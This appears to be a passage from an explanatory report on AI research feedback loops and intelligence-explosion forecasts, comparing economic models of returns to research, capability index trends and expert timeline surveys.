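The fraction on the left is the return to research. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of about 1.

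The last factor, how strongly capabilities respond to efficiency, is about 6.5 when $C$ is the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points to the index.

Nobody has measured the middle factor, the effect of better models on research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

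They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. By the time Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, scoring 16 points higher, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

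The 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. If the first eight points had raised productivity by half, the next eight would have had to raise it by about 13 per cent each to reach the fourfold gain. So the latest models could be close to the threshold even though the average is well below it.

#### How much weight the numbers can bear

The fourfold gain comes from the staff survey that METR criticised, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very probably too high. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Even an accurate figure for people's output would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

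The threshold is just as uncertain. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates vary widely, partly because some cover only pre-training and others the whole of development. If the other inputs stay the same, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (the value used) | 15% |
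| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies don't publish how they divide their research spending, so outsiders can't tell how much difference this makes.

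The conclusion that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining is therefore fragile. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Narrow acceleration

The basic model uses one number for capability, so it in effect assumes that AI research needs the same skills as other work. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so a strong enough feedback loop could make algorithms improve faster and faster, whatever happened to broad capabilities.

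Broad capabilities would also accelerate only if they kept responding strongly enough to better algorithms. Suppose the feedback loops add up to 1.2, which is above 1, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but each 1 per cent rise in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows while AI research speeds up.

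A shortage of data or feedback could weaken the effect. For example, more efficient training doesn't help a company find out sooner whether a business plan was any good.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably include mathematics and much of programming, where answers are easy to check, and perhaps parts of chemistry that computers can simulate. The acceleration might barely affect world output, in which case it would not count as a takeoff under Christiano's test.

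The mixed results of the transfer experiments make this split more plausible, but they don't show how long it could last. Those experiments tested the effects of practice, whereas an AI researcher produces training methods, and people can apply a better method to any subject for which they have data. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that tries to raise benchmark scores and discovers how to learn from far fewer examples. That discovery would help in fields where data is scarce, so a narrow acceleration could quickly become a broad one.

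### Growth spurts

Acceleration might also be real but brief, because AI will probably help with some parts of model development more than others. Suppose training has two necessary steps whose computing costs add together. If the steps have efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$, overall efficiency is given by

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Now suppose AI improves only the second step, and $A_1$ stays at 1:

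| $A_2$ | Total cost | Overall efficiency $A$ | Effect on $A$ of a further 1% rise in $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.01% |

A hundredfold improvement in one step less than doubles overall efficiency, and most of the gain comes from the first tenfold. The arithmetic is the same as Amdahl's law. Someone who measured the feedback early might find a total above 1 and predict a long acceleration, but progress would stall until AI learned to improve the other step too.

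Some parts of the process also have limited room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A METR test cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that easy gains can run out quickly. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each additional 1 per cent of speed. The agents' results came from a single run.

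Limited hardware could also end a spurt, because many algorithmic improvements have worked best in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which $C = \min(A, T) \times T$, where $T$ is the computing power used for training. With $T$ fixed at 10, capability rises until $A$ reaches 10 and then stays at 100, however good the algorithms become. They also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their companies kept buying more chips, so an AI working with fixed hardware might avoid this limit by looking for different ones.

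### Returns once AI does all the research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) covers a later stage, when AI can do every task in AI research. In its toy example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

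- If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress fizzles out.
- If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. On paper, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

The outcome depends on $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. Forethought takes its estimates from Epoch AI's studies of particular fields:

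| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Most of these records are of narrow systems, and they support opposite forecasts, with chess implying a fizzle and computer vision an explosion. Forethought gives computer vision more weight because it is closer to leading AI work, and mentions a preliminary finding that $r$ is at least as high for language models.

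In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for $r$, with a median of 1.2. They also guess that full automation would immediately make software progress about 8 times as fast, and that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before reaching its limits. Using simulations that assume no growth in computing power, they put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20 per cent. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

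These forecasts conflict less with the calibration of Cunningham and colleagues than they seem to. Their return to research, 1, plays much the same role as $r$ and is close to its value of 1.2. The two differ more in how much AI contributes. Davidson and Houlden assume that 1 per cent better software means 1 per cent more research labour, because AI supplies all of it. At 9 per cent per index point, the present figure is only about 0.6 per cent. Both figures could be right if AI takes over the rest of the work.

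### Does the curve go to infinity?

In many of these models, once the feedback is strong enough, capability reaches infinity on a particular date. Few people expect this literally, but some think the curve could be a good guide until physical limits intervene. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the infinity comes largely from treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement happens in cycles, because someone has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help with the next one.

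Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. In a continuous model, it becomes infinite after one year. If instead each cycle takes a year and adds the square of current capability, the values from the start through year five are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but capability remains finite after any number of years.

Growth to infinity requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the time per cycle has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. If cycles take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. If they instead take 1 year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so capability is finite on every date. When cycles shorten fast enough, even small gains from each one can add up to infinity.

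Ord doubts that cycles can keep shrinking. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but that affects only a small part of its ability. New chip-making technology can take decades. Ord thinks it more likely that growth will speed up as machines replace people, settle into a much faster exponential once cycles can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

Forethought is more optimistic about getting around this obstacle, because better algorithms could keep shortening experiments and training runs. Ord expects those savings to reach a limit. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which some software progress goes into faster training, and their broad conclusions still held.

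Ord disagrees with Cunningham and colleagues mainly about how much we can infer from a measurement. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as something that can hold at one moment and fail later, and they reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity. Ord accepts that a total above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but thinks the evidence is limited because the outcome depends on how the feedback changes at capability levels that nobody has reached. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent would look explosive, but it would never reach infinity if the pattern continued.

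For anyone worried about the next few years, the speed of AI progress matters more than whether it could continue to infinity. Ord points out that if progress became ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of advances at the old pace.

Phil Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) raises a separate problem. Most forecasts assume that doubling the number of AI researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. But no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others, and AI researchers face the same limit. Copies of one model also tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

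If methods for dividing up the work improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may come later, or automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising. This weakens the case for an explosion based on historical estimates of $r$, because an $r$ above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion. In Trammell's model, an $r$ below 1 still rules out an explosion if outside inputs stay fixed.

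### Can narrow curves forecast general ones?

The record of a narrow field can show how quickly improvements get harder to find, but not how strongly AI will feed back into AI research, because a chess engine doesn't help anyone write a better chess engine. Computer vision had no such feedback either in the years Epoch studied. Anyone who uses these fields to forecast general systems has to add an assumption about how much research the general system can do.

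The shape of a narrow system's progress curve also depends on the scale. Elo ratings measure playing strength logarithmically, so steady gains in Elo mean exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same chess results can therefore be described as linear or exponential improvement.

Some narrow measures could reach infinity without much change in other abilities. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test. It could still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

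A broad index avoids some of these problems. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models had been gaining 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. The size of the acceleration therefore depends on where one divides the data, but it is large in both analyses.

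Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026, so the trend pointed to about 168 by early November. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, about five months ahead of the trend. One model is weak evidence of a new trend, particularly as the margin of error on Fable 5's score was about three points either way.

Growth in effective compute can explain the 14-point trend without self-sustaining acceleration. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines spending, better chips and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. With the factor of 6.5 from the elasticity model, that would add about 15 points a year. If companies stopped adding computing power and efficiency still tripled each year, the gain would be only about 7 points a year. Extending the trend therefore assumes that investment will keep growing.

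It also assumes that abilities will keep rising together, even though models with similar scores, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, can differ widely on real work.

### What the experts are predicting

Survey dates vary as widely as the models' results, partly because the survey questions cover different degrees of generality. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Such a system would need every skill involved in AI development, but it might be of little use for other work, such as arguing a case in court.

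The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked about something much broader, an AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) expected it in 2047. They answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results.

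In an earlier METR pilot study, from August 2025, experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

| Forecast | Prediction | What it assumes about generality |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the index | About 14 points a year | Abilities in different subjects keep rising together |
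| Cunningham and colleagues, basic model | No self-sustaining acceleration yet | One capability serves both research and the economy |
| Cunningham and colleagues, split model | Research may accelerate alone | Research skills can separate from other skills |
| Davidson and Houlden | About a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in one | AI can do all AI research, and more effective compute keeps raising capabilities as it has recently |
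| Clark | 60% chance by the end of 2028 | AI can do everything involved in building a successor |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Medians of 2047 and 2050 | AI must excel in every mainly non-physical occupation |

Clark's date and the panel's could both be right if AI research accelerates long before other work does. But an AI that could build its own successor might also work out how to train it for the remaining occupations, which would make a gap of about 20 years hard to explain. The panel's medians make the most sense if the last few occupations prove very hard to automate, since a single exception would delay the milestone.
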